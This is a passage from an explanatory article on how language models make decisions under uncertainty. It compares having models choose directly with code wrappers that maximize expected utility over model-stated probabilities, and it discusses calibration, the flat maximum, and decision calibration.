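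A program that picked the best fruit whenever it was available, and guessed otherwise, would average 68.6%. One that ranked the fruits correctly but swapped the top two would fail on the 32 sets that contain both and score 73.3%, the same as *DeLLMa*. A model that ranked the two best fruits last would score about 22%, even with the other five in perfect order. Misplacing one or two fruits could therefore account for the whole gap between *DeLLMa* and o1-preview. The usual margin of error for a score of 73.3% on 120 independent problems, about 8 points, is much too small here.

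The stock problems seem to have the same structure, judging by the scores Chen and colleagues list for each number of options. One version of *DeLLMa* chose correctly in 14 of the 21 pairs, six of the seven sets of six stocks, and the one set of seven. A program that picked the month's best stock whenever it was an option, and otherwise chose at random, would average 13.5, 6.2 and 1. A model that happens to favor the best stock gets more than half of the problems right, which would also explain an odd result in the same study. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, got 60.0% of the stock problems right when asked directly.

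The farming comparison also omits the obvious baseline of picking the fruit with the highest current revenue per acre. A few lines of code could do this without a language model or a forecast. In the published example, apples yield 19,000 pounds an acre at $0.244 a pound, or $4,636 an acre, and avocados yield 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, or $6,974 an acre. Without the baseline's score, it's hard to say how much of *DeLLMa*'s 73.3% required reasoning about uncertainty.

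### Where the gain came from

*DeLLMa* got 60.0% of the 120 farming problems right with GPT-4's forecasts and 58.3% with equal probabilities instead, a difference of two problems. GPT-4 had scored 27.5% when asked directly, so about 31 points of the improvement remained without the forecasts. Those runs used 16 sampled states per fruit, and increasing that to 64 added another 13 points.

Equal probabilities still contain a little information, because the model chose which values to list. But the result suggests that most of the gain came from the ranking step, where GPT-4 compared outcomes such as "avocados, with the price up and the yield down" and "apples, with both unchanged". Given current prices and yields, this comparison is close to arithmetic, and averaging over many states prevents a single vivid scenario from determining the choice.

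*DeLLMa* did almost as well without the model's probabilities, so its success is weak evidence that applying a correct rule to those probabilities is reliable. It is better evidence for having a model compare specific outcomes before an option is chosen. Claude 3 is a partial exception, because it got ten fewer problems right without its probabilities.

### *DecisionFlow* on the same problems

In *DecisionFlow*, the model lists the attributes that matter for each option, gives each a weight, drops those with low weights and writes a formula that adds up the rest. The published algorithm then picks the option with the highest total. That step could be done in code, but in the decision prompt that Chen and colleagues print for a medical triage task, the model scores the attributes, calculates the totals and names its choice. At least for triage, then, the model is following a rule in its prompt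 rather than being run inside a wrapper.

Taking the maximum in code prevents errors like one they list, in which the model correctly calculated a score of 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then chose the one with 1.17.

With GPT-4, *DecisionFlow* scored 74.5% on farming and 65.6% on stocks, above the 70.0% and 62.5% that Chen and colleagues list as *DeLLMa*'s best. *DecisionFlow*'s farming score depends heavily on how many factors the program keeps for each fruit. With GPT-4o, it was 45.8% with one factor, 52.5% with two, 76.7% with three and 59.2% with all of them. The main results use three factors, the setting that scored best on the same 120 problems, so they probably overstate how well the method would do on new ones.

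Chen and colleagues also ran *DeLLMa* with GPT-4o, and its advantage on farming disappeared. Its two main versions scored 27.5% and 44.2%, while GPT-4o scored 50.8% when asked directly. On stocks, one version beat GPT-4o's direct answers by about 7 points and the other tied with them. These results call for some caution because a few figures differ between the paper's tables. GPT-4o's farming score with step-by-step prompting is 56.7% in one table and 31.7% in another. Still, this reversal on farming is what one would expect if the original gain came from correcting GPT-4's particular mistakes about a few fruits.

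### Probabilities learned from repeated trials

Probabilities made a clearer difference in a system that learned them from observed frequencies. In *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict how people respond in negotiations and other conversations. To make the training data, they saved the state of a simulated conversation, replayed the same action from that state 50 times, and counted how often each kind of reply followed. For each candidate action, the trained model predicts several replies, their probabilities and the value of the result.

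The program then averages those values. If a buyer accepts a $90 offer with probability 0.6 and an $80 offer with probability 0.9, the expected revenue is $54 at $90 and $72 at $80, so the seller should ask for $80. The program removes options that break a constraint or that another option beats on every measure. A language model then chooses among the rest, so the system is only partly a wrapper.

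In a simulated marketplace, customers using this system reached an average utility of 272.8, compared with 180.0 for a model acting alone and 195.5 for one that chose among several of its own proposals without predictions. The average was 206.1 when the predictor gave only one reply for each action. Pham and colleagues found that keeping several possible replies and their predicted probabilities improved results in all five of their environments.

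Fifty recorded outcomes per action are a much better source of probabilities than *DeLLMa*'s verbal grades, but few firms can replay their own decisions 50 times. The participants in these negotiations were also language models.

### Separating confidence from the choice

A simpler experiment has a model decide whether to answer an exam question. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them the score for a right answer and for a wrong one. Refusing to answer scored zero. If the model is right with probability p, it should answer when

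p × (score if right) + (1 − p) × (score if wrong) > 0

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −8, maximizing expected score means answering only when the probability of being right is above 8/9, or about 0.89. If a right answer scores 8 and a wrong one −1, the threshold falls to 1/9, and even a random guess is worthwhile.

The models did badly when one prompt gave them both the question and the scoring. In an extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was never worse than answering. The models still refused only 6–42% of the questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the exam question and offered a plain gamble with the same scores, the models refused 93–99% of the time. They could use the scores to decide whether to refuse, but often failed to do so while also working on a hard question.

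Wu and colleagues then split the task into three calls, one each for the answer, the confidence and the choice. The table shows average scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

| Right / wrong | Answer if p exceeds | One prompt with the scoring | Three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
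| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Making a separate call for each of the three steps helped a great deal when the penalty for mistakes was high. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not help consistently, apparently because the models then rarely calculated the expected value. The separate calls also helped two reasoning models. With a penalty of 8, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

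When the penalty for a mistake was small, three calls did slightly worse than one because the models refused questions they should have guessed at. The models still made the final choice in this experiment. Code would have answered whenever the stated confidence was above 0.20 or 0.11, which should happen nearly always with four options. Replacing the third call with one line of code would therefore remove most of that loss.

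The scores in the first two rows are also negative, which code would not fix. A program that refused every question would score zero, so even the three-call version did worse than never answering. If its confidence had been calibrated and it had followed the rule, it would have answered only when it expected to gain, and its average score could not have been much below zero. The model's final choices may account for some of the loss, but overconfidence probably caused much of it.

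Wu and colleagues found that the model's confidence figures were better calibrated when the second call included only the letter of the answer, not the reasoning behind it. Leaving the reasoning out led to better final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### A solver and a model with the same information

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, came closer to isolating the rule. They simulated a coding agent that moves between 46 states, where each move takes some minutes of work and leads to other states with known probabilities. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices under uncertainty. If V(s) is the lowest expected time needed to finish from state s, then

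V(s) = min over moves a of [cost(s, a) + sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

A program can solve these equations for all the states together and store the best move for each. This extends expected-utility maximization to a sequence of decisions, with time as the quantity to minimize.

Claude Opus 5.5 estimated all the probabilities from a one-page description of the task. Vatsa and Eiers solved the problem once with these estimates and once with the true probabilities. They then had models themselves choose a move in every state.

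| Who chooses the move | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.9 |
| Solver with the model's estimates | 29.9 |
| Model, after reasoning | 32.2 |
| Model, quick judgment | 33.0 |

Errors in the estimates added no measurable time, while letting the model choose added 8–10%. This experiment is the most direct evidence here for a wrapper, because the solver took its probabilities from a language model and still chose better than the models did. The models' choices differed from the best ones in more than 40% of states, so many of their mistakes must have added little time.

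However, Claude also invented the simulated task, including its true probabilities, which another instance of Claude then estimated. Two instances of the same model family are likely to make similar assumptions about how often a test fails or a fix works, so the estimates may have been closer to the truth than they would be for a real team's code. The list of states was also complete by design, so the simulation avoided the danger of a missing state. The reasoned choices came from an older model, Claude Opus 5, so the gap between 29.9 and 32.2 may be smaller for current models.

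### Better beliefs or a better rule

Outside that simulation, Vatsa and Eiers took their main probabilities from data, not from a language model's estimates. For a phone company's support line, they counted faults in past cases. Among 1,013 customers who could not send picture messages, 750 were abroad with roaming turned off, so the program gave that fault a probability of 0.74. For inventory decisions, the program used statistical forecasts of demand and delivery times. When data are scarce, they suggest starting with a model's estimate and giving it the same weight as a fixed number of past cases.

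The inventory results show how much the forecasts and the ordering rule each contributed. The benchmark has 1,320 problems in which a shop decides how much stock to order, and the score rewards profit on sales after storage costs. Vatsa and Eiers started with a published ordering rule, gave it better forecasts, and then replaced the rule.

| Forecasts | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Published rule | 0.445 |
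| Improved | Published rule | 0.531 |
| Improved | Solved rule that ignores uncertainty after the next step | 0.611 |
| Improved | Solved rule that plans for continuing uncertainty | 0.625 |

Better forecasts and better rules added about equally to the score, 0.086 and 0.094. The split could differ if the rules were improved first, since a better rule might help less when forecasts are poor. The best published method had scored 0.538. On 60 random problems, the solved rule scored 0.598 without calling a model, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.560 using the strongest published strategy. Vatsa and Eiers developed their forecasts while looking at results on the whole benchmark, which may have helped their program a little.

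The code did less well on a third task. When an automated test fails at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the cause may be a real fault in new code or a random glitch. The program can run the test again, pay for a language model to read the error log, dismiss the failure, undo the change or call a developer. A developer's check takes 15 minutes, missing a fault loses two hours and undoing a change needlessly loses one hour. When another test isn't worthwhile, the program should dismiss the failure if the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, undo the change if it is above 0.75, and otherwise call a developer.

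The program's decisions cost $14.16 each on 169 failures for which Mozilla's records contained every outcome the evaluation required. Decisions by an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, cost $13.23 each when it was given the same prices and probabilities, and so did a fixed rule of rerunning the failed test once and then calling a developer. The difference between the program and the fixed rule was within the margin of error. The program looked cheaper when Vatsa and Eiers simulated the missing outcomes of other failures, but they don't count this as evidence because a simulation can favor the program.

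Miscalibration raised costs here. Before Vatsa and Eiers adjusted the program's probabilities, only 72% of the failures in its most confident group were real faults, just below the 75% needed to justify undoing a change. The adjustment lowered the average cost from $16.18 to $14.16.

### Executing a policy or describing it in the prompt

Once a program has found the best moves, a builder can either have code carry them out or put them in the model's prompt. Vatsa and Eiers compared the two methods on the support line, using 114 simulated customers who could not send picture messages. The agent has to find every fault on the phone, and a checklist gives the order in which to look for them. When code carries out the policy, the model writes only the replies that the policy doesn't cover. The model in every row but the last is Qwen3.8-27B.

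| Arrangement | Problems solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Checklist in the prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Checklist and all message templates in the prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
| Checklist in the prompt, reasoning on | 103 | 19.5 |
| Code carries out the policy, no model | 90 | 0 |
| Code carries out the policy, model writes the rest | 102 | 4.9 |
| The same, reasoning on | 112 | 0.76 |
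| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |

A policy in the prompt solved about as many problems as the same policy in code if it was detailed enough or the model used enough reasoning. But the model still had to run on every turn, so the number of calls did not fall. When the model used reasoning for the remaining replies, the policy in code solved more problems with fewer calls.

The optimization itself contributed little to these results. The program had ordered the checks by how likely each was to find a fault per turn of conversation. When Vatsa and Eiers used the order in the company's own guide instead, the system solved 103 problems, one more than with the optimized order. With a random order, it solved 97. The code helped by making every check. The model alone failed on 83 problems, and in 76 of them it had handed the customer to a human while there were still checks to try. A large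 gain from moving decisions into code may therefore come from consistency and not from expected utilities, so builders who see one should also test a simple fixed rule.

How well the method performs also depends on how much of the work consists of making choices. When the agent was fixing issues in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the program could decide only 15–22% of the agent's turns in advance. With the program, 19 of 63 attempts succeeded, the same number as with a rule that stopped the agent at its first passing test.

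### Training the model to follow the rule

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behavior, is the main alternative to a wrapper. Vatsa and Eiers trained Qwen3.8-27B on successful support conversations by Claude Opus 5.5. On a fresh set of 114 problems, the trained model solved 100, while the original model solved 31 on the same day. The trained model still needed 17.6 calls per conversation. When code carried out the policy, the original model solved 109 problems with 1.5 calls per conversation.

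In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tried to teach small models to minimize expected cost, so that the models would stop making choices that contradict their stated probabilities, or changing those probabilities when payoffs appear. They combined their 200 cases with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the payoffs, such as an insurance policy, a bet or a fee for an intervention. Each training example contained the average of five probabilities the model had earlier given for the case, followed by the action with the lower expected cost under that average.

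Code can compute that action from the probability and the costs. The training examples were in effect a wrapper's decisions, so a model that learned them perfectly would only match the wrapper. The training also preserved the model's probabilities whether or not they were accurate, so it could make the decisions consistent but not better informed.

All six models improved. In short answers without reasoning, the shift caused by payoffs fell from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. The models applied the decision rule well to new subjects, and for five of them the error rate was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects. They applied it less well to new descriptions of the payoffs. When training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, 16–43% of short answers in that class still contradicted the stated probability.

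Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models erred in fewer than 2% of cases. But on unfamiliar classes, three models did worse than they had before training, when a prompt just told them to compare expected values. They seem to have learned particular kinds of wording more than the general rule. A wrapper avoids this problem if somebody enters the costs as numbers.

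Fine-tuning is more clearly useful when the costs are given as text and may be incomplete. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with irrelevant sentences of the same length. Without fine-tuning, the models' short answers were correct about which costs were missing, if any, in 11–43% of cases. After fine-tuning, they were correct in 85% of cases for one model and at least 93% for the other five.

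The best overall system used two trained models. One checked whether the costs were complete, and the other made the decision if they were. The system gave the right result in 88–99% of cases for five of the six models. A builder could add the same kind of check before a wrapper, so that the code doesn't run the calculation when nobody has stated what a missed defect costs.

### The cost in model calls

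The table compares how many times each system calls a language model.

| System | Calls with the system | Calls when the model decides directly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper with known costs, one probability | 1 | 1 |
| The same wrapper, averaging five probabilities | 5 | 1 |
| *DeLLMa*, four fruits, 16 states each | 3 | 1 |
| *DeLLMa*, four fruits, 64 states each | 10 | 1 |
| Separate calls for answer, confidence and choice | 3 | 1 |
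| Trained check for missing costs, then a trained decision model | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Solved policy for phone support, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.25–0.61 per conversation | 15.6–17.0 per conversation |

*DeLLMa*'s figures seem to cover only the ranking step, because ranking 256 state-option pairs in overlapping batches already takes about ten calls. This version of *DeLLMa* uses about 20,600 tokens (word fragments a model processes) per decision, compared with 495 for a direct question. Liu and colleagues put its cost at $0.09–0.37 per problem and that of o1-preview, which also uses many tokens to reason, at $0.21.

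For a one-off decision, a wrapper usually needs at least as many calls as asking the model directly. It saves calls only when the same decision comes up repeatedly and it can reuse its probabilities and choices. On one set of support problems, the solved policy cut the cost of using Claude Opus 5.5 from $0.49 to about $0.01 per conversation. At that rate, a wrapper that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations. A firm that decides on a few recalls a year will never save that much. But a few extra calls cost very little compared with a missed defect, so the firm should choose whichever method makes better decisions.

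## What miscalibrated probabilities cost a correct rule

Once a firm has listed every option and state and set the costs, only a wrong probability can make a wrapper choose badly. Many wrong probabilities do no harm. In a two-option problem, an error changes the choice only if it puts the probability on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

### The loss from one wrong probability

Let p be the true probability of a defect. In the recall example, recalling the batch costs 1 − p on average and leaving it on sale costs 9p, so recalling is better by 9p − (1 − p) = 10 × (p − 0.1). For any pair of error costs,

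EU(act) − EU(do not act) = (cFP + cFN) × (p − p*)

where p* is the threshold. If the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of p*, the code makes the choice it would have made with the truth and loses nothing. If they are on opposite sides, it takes the worse option and the expected loss is

loss = (cFP + cFN) × |p − p*|

Here are some examples with the recall's costs:

| Stated probability | True probability | Code's choice | Expected loss |
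|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | Recall | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | Recall | 0.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | Recall | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | No recall | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | No recall | 2 |

The size of an error matters only if it puts the stated probability on the wrong side of the threshold. When the true probability is 0.05, stating 0.15 causes the same loss as stating 0.99. When it is 0.95, stating 0.60 causes no loss. The direction of the error also matters, because overstating the probability can lose at most 1, the loss from a needless recall, while understating it can lose up to 9.

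The same forecasts can be harmless to one user and harm another. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who says 0.4 when the event happens 20% of the time and 0.6 when it happens 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.2, which is large, but someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.5 loses nothing. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 would wrongly act on every forecast of 0.4.

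Adding an option moves the thresholds. Suppose the firm can also inspect a batch for 0.3, which is the best choice for any probability between about 0.03 and 0.7. If the model's probability is 0.15 and the calibrated one is 0.05, the error now causes no loss, because the code chooses inspection either way. But if the model's probability is 0.60 and the calibrated one is 0.95, the firm now loses 0.25 in expectation, because it pays 0.3 for an inspection when a recall has an expected cost of 0.05.

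### Why moderate errors often cost little

Over many decisions, small errors reduce the average payoff only slightly. Decision theorists call this a flat maximum because expected value hardly changes with small departures from the best decision rule. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, remarked that researchers had rediscovered it "perhaps a dozen times", usually with dismay. They studied how psychologists pay participants in experiments and found that using the wrong cutoff barely reduces a participant's pay.

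In one of their cases, there are two options and the true probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone acts when the probability exceeds t instead of p*. Only the cases between t and p* go wrong, and adding up their losses gives

average loss = (cFP + cFN) × (t − p*)² / 2

Halving the distance cuts the loss to a quarter, because the distance is squared. A consistent bias in a model's probabilities has the same effect as a wrong cutoff. If a model always reports half the true probability, the code recalls a batch only when the true probability is above 0.2. The average loss is 10 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.05 per batch. The average cost with perfect probabilities is 0.45, so this large bias raises costs by only 11%.

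Random errors follow the same pattern. If they are small and unrelated to the true probability, the average loss is about

(cFP + cFN) × f × (mean squared error) / 2

where f is the density of true probabilities near the threshold, which is 1 if they are spread evenly. Errors of about 0.05 would cost the firm 0.0125 per batch, or 3% of the unavoidable cost. A flat maximum may also be part of the reason that *DeLLMa* chose crops almost as well with equal probabilities as with GPT-4's forecasts.

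Von Winterfeldt and Edwards express their results as percentages of the best possible earnings, which can mislead because the percentages depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. If a person earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 loses at most about 8%, and drawing a new cutoff at random each time loses less than 12%. If a wrong answer instead cost one cent, the best choices would stay the same, but the same range of cutoffs would lose up to 25%. A builder should therefore look at the absolute loss.

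The result describes averages, so it does not limit the loss in a single decision, such as the batch with a true probability of 0.30 in the table. Average losses are small if most cases are so close to the threshold that the choice hardly matters, or so far away that errors rarely move the probability across it. They are larger if most cases lie in between. When there are many options, von Winterfeldt and Edwards assume that they are closely spaced, so that a slightly wrong probability leads to an option almost as good as the best. A firm choosing between closing a factory and keeping it open has no such neighboring option. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also concede that a small percentage loss on a huge decision is still a lot of money, since 1% of a billion dollars is $10 million.

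### Rare events with high stakes

The flat maximum fails most badly when the event is rare and missing it is very harmful. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 999 for a missed disaster, so the threshold for acting is 0.001. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model states 0.0005, the code does nothing, and the expected loss is 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9 higher than if it had acted. An error of less than one percentage point therefore adds as much expected loss as nine false alarms. In the recall example, an error of that size could add at most 0.095.

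The cutoff formula shows the same contrast. If true probabilities are spread evenly, raising the cutoff by 0.05 adds about 3% to the firm's costs in the recall example, but 250% with the costs from the disaster example.

Overstating the risk is much less dangerous than understating it. If the true probability is 0.0005 and the model's estimate is 0.01, the loss is 0.5. But these losses can add up when a program makes thousands of decisions and nearly all the cases are harmless.

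The usual scores barely register the dangerous errors. Stating a probability that is off by e raises the expected Brier score by e². Stating 0.0005 instead of 0.01 therefore adds 0.00009 to the score, while the harmless error of stating 0.60 instead of 0.95 adds 0.1225. Sun and colleagues use a theorem by Mark Schervish that explains why. For a stated probability r and an outcome y of 1 or 0,

(r − y)² = 2 × the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the loss at threshold t

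where the loss at threshold t is t for a false positive and 1 − t for a false negative. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, and thresholds below 0.01 make up only 1% of the range. A model can have an excellent Brier score and still be useless at a threshold of 0.001.

Detecting an underestimate of a rare disaster's probability can take many cases. If the model's estimate is 0.0005 and the true probability is 0.01, there is still a 37% chance that 100 cases will pass without a disaster, which would seem to confirm the estimate.

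### Belief loss and the optimization residual

A wrapper with imperfect probabilities may still choose better than the model would by itself. Sun and colleagues compare the two by splitting the loss of a direct decision into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

All three terms use expected losses under the true probability:

- Total regret is the loss of the model's direct decision minus the loss of the best option.
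- Belief loss is the loss of the belief-implied choice minus the loss of the best option.
- The optimization residual is the loss of the direct decision minus the loss of the belief-implied choice.

When the utilities are given, a wrapper always chooses the option with the highest expected utility under the model's stated probabilities, so its regret equals the belief loss. The residual is therefore how much lower the wrapper's regret is than that of the model's direct decision, and a negative residual means the wrapper's regret is higher.

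Suppose a batch has a true defect probability of 0.05, and the model outputs 0.04 but still decides to recall. The belief loss is 0 and the residual is 0.5, so a wrapper would have avoided a loss of 0.5. Now suppose the true probability is 0.30, and the model outputs 0.05 but again decides to recall. The direct decision is right, and the wrapper would have replaced it with a wrong one. The belief loss is 2 and the residual is −2.

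To measure these quantities, Sun and colleagues used problems with known true probabilities. They gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present, which the prompt did not mention. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability for the new case and chose an action under nine pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The regrets below are shares of the largest possible loss under each pair of costs, averaged over the nine.

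With no features or only one, several models had zero regret at every threshold: GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. A wrapper could not have improved on them. With three features, seven of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting had a total regret of 0.005. All of it was belief loss, so a wrapper would again have tied with the model.

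Models that did not reason had the opposite problem. With three features and no reasoning, Qwen 3.6 had a total regret of 0.149. Only 0.017 of that was belief loss, so a wrapper would have removed almost 90% of the regret. The table shows some of the results with five features.

| Model and reasoning effort | Direct decision (total regret) | Wrapper (belief loss) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
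| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |

For GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the residual seems to come from difficulty applying the costs, because its choices matched its stated probability no more than 90% of the time even when it had that probability in context. At medium effort, the residual was 0.004 in separate conversations and 0.0003 when the model had its own probability in context, so code had almost nothing left to correct.

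In the last row, a wrapper would have done worse than the model. The 95% margin on Gemini 3.5 Flash's residual is 0.007, so taken alone the result is unlikely to be noise, though it is the most negative of 18 residuals. Sun and colleagues suggest that a residual can be negative when a model bases its decision on a different belief from the one it reports. This matches the evidence from medical cases that a model's actions can reflect information missing from its stated probabilities. They also found a negative residual on this kind of problem in a small model, Qwen3-8B, when it chose an action right after stating its probability, and its choices sometimes made up for errors in that probability.

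Much of the strong models' belief loss may come from a reasonable assumption about the data. With five features, the prompt listed 50 past cases for each number of features present, but often only about five matched the new case exactly. The true probability is based on all 50. Sun and colleagues recalculated the regrets using the frequency among exact matches as the correct answer. With three features, the seven combinations that had a regret of 0.005 fell to zero. With five, GPT-5.5's regret at medium effort fell from 0.021 to about zero. These models had apparently estimated the probability from exact matches and acted correctly on that estimate. A builder who knows how the factors combine should say so in the prompt, because no decision rule can recover that information afterward.

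Gemini 3.5 Flash still did better without a wrapper after the change of reference. By the new standard, its direct decisions had a regret of about 0.004, while a wrapper's would have been 0.024. But the change did reverse another result. By the original standard, the best wrapper used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with minimal reasoning, and its regret of 0.011 was lower than that of any model deciding directly. By the new standard, its regret was about 0.026. So the experiment doesn't settle whether to build a wrapper around a cheap model or let a better one reason.

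### Training for beliefs or for decisions

The decomposition also shows what kind of training helps a wrapper. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on three tasks: the synthetic tables, hail warnings based on an expert-built weather model, and decisions about patients with possible respiratory infections. They rewarded one version for accurate probabilities and another for good decisions. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the belief loss, which is a wrapper's regret, and the regret of the model's direct decisions.

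| Task | Rewarded for | Direct decision | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tables | Probabilities | −0.031 | −0.045 |
| Synthetic tables | Decisions | −0.015 | −0.013 |
| Hail warnings | Probabilities | −0.024 | −0.125 |
| Hail warnings | Decisions | −0.184 | −0.020 |
| Patients | Probabilities | −0.025 | −0.079 |
| Patients | Decisions | −0.180 | −0.035 |

On the two more realistic tasks, rewarding decisions made the model much better at deciding but barely improved its probabilities. Sun and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. A wrapper would gain little from such a model, because its code doesn't use the action the model chooses. Training on probabilities improved the model's own decisions only slightly, but a wrapper would have received the full benefit of the better probabilities. Mixing the two kinds of training improved both decisions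 and probabilities. A builder who fine-tunes a model for a wrapper should therefore reward accurate probabilities and should not judge the result by the model's direct decisions.

### What calibration guarantees

Nobody knows the true probability for a real batch, so a builder cannot calculate belief loss case by case. Calibration is a weaker property that a builder can check against outcomes, and it is enough to justify maximizing expected utility.

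The proof is short. Take all the cases in which the model states a particular probability v. A rule that uses only this number cannot tell these cases apart. If the model is calibrated, the event happens in a share v of them, so choosing option a in all of them gives an average utility of

v × U(event, a) + (1 − v) × U(no event, a)

This is the expected utility the code computes. The code picks the option with the highest value, so no other option or random mixture of options does better on this group. The same holds for every v, so no rule that uses only the stated probability can do better overall.

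Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, also prove the converse, that if maximizing expected utility is the best way to use a model's probabilities in every decision problem, those probabilities must be calibrated. When the probabilities are miscalibrated, the best rule first replaces each one with how often the event occurs when the model states that probability, then maximizes expected utility. A builder can estimate those frequencies by fitting a recalibration function to past cases.

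If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, acting on the stated probabilities loses at most twice the expected calibration error per decision, compared with the best rule that uses the same numbers. For a problem with two options, the loss formula limits this loss to (cFP + cFN) × calibration error. The made-up record of 100 batches from the start had a calibration error of 0.04, so miscalibration could have added up to 0.4 per batch, or 40 in total. It added nothing, because both stated probabilities were on the same side of the 0.1 threshold as the actual frequencies, so the total cost of 57 was the lowest that any rule could achieve from those two numbers.

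The guarantee is limited to rules that use only the stated probability, and a calibrated probability may contain almost no information. A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but on that record, acting on the base rate gives a loss of 87, compared with 57 for the miscalibrated model and 117 for never recalling anything.

Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the firm's batches come from a supplier with a defect rate of 2% and half from one with a rate of 14%, and the model outputs 0.08 for all of them. The model is calibrated, and the code leaves every batch on sale. A rule that also used the supplier's name would recall the second supplier's batches and save 0.4 on each. Gopalan and Hu give a similar example, in which a model is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history. A stronger property,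 multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of many such groups.

### Asking only for the accuracy that decisions need

With more than two states, even ordinary calibration is hard to check. Full calibration requires that, among all cases where the model gives the same list of probabilities, each state occurs with the frequency listed for it. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, and most lists will appear only once in any record of the model's forecasts.

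Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement, decision calibration. It ignores errors that could not affect a decision. For a given set of possible loss functions, it requires that

average loss predicted from the probabilities = average loss that actually occurs

for each loss function in the set and for each decision rule that is optimal under one of them. This has two consequences. A user with one of those loss functions cannot do better by switching to the rule for another. The user also knows in advance how large the average loss will be, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never.

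The requirement is easier to meet because there are usually few actions. To check one rule, a builder sorts past cases by the action the rule chose and compares the average stated probabilities in each group with the observed frequencies. K actions give only K groups, however many states there are. Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to check all such rules grows only polynomially with the number of actions and states.

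Of the 100 recorded batches, the 60 that the code left on sale pass this check. The 40 it recalled fail because their stated defect rate was 15% and the observed rate was 25%. The choices were still right, but the code would have predicted a total cost of 61 instead of 57.

If both groups pass, reversing the choice for either whole group would not help. The average of several probabilities above 0.1 is also above 0.1, so if it matches the observed frequency, recalling is the right choice for the group. But passing at one threshold doesn't prove that the threshold is in the best place. Suppose half the recalled batches have a stated probability of 0.12 and a true probability of 0.05, and for the other half these are 0.50 and 0.57. Both averages are 0.31, so the group passes, yet raising the cutoff to 0.2 would save 0.5 on each batch in the first half. Full decision calibration would detect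 this because it also checks other thresholds.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a model that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories. In their example, a hospital decides whether to treat each patient. Before the researchers adjusted the probabilities, the hospital's actual losses were generally much larger than predicted, and afterward the two nearly matched. Over 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each, the adjustment clearly improved the predictions of loss but improved the decisions only slightly. This is expected from the loss formula, since many corrections do not move a probability across a threshold. The benefits were smaller for a general image classifier with 1,000 categories.

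Decision calibration shares some limits with ordinary calibration. It concerns averages, so a hospital cannot use it to promise an individual patient a low expected loss, and a forecaster who always states the base rates satisfies it perfectly.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts with a forecaster that always predicts the base rate. A decision maker's regret is the utility they would have got by always acting on the base rate minus the utility they got by acting on the forecasts. The U-calibration error is the largest regret possible for any decision maker whose utilities lie between −1 and 1. If it is close to zero, nobody who trusts the forecasts will do much worse than they would have done with the base rate.

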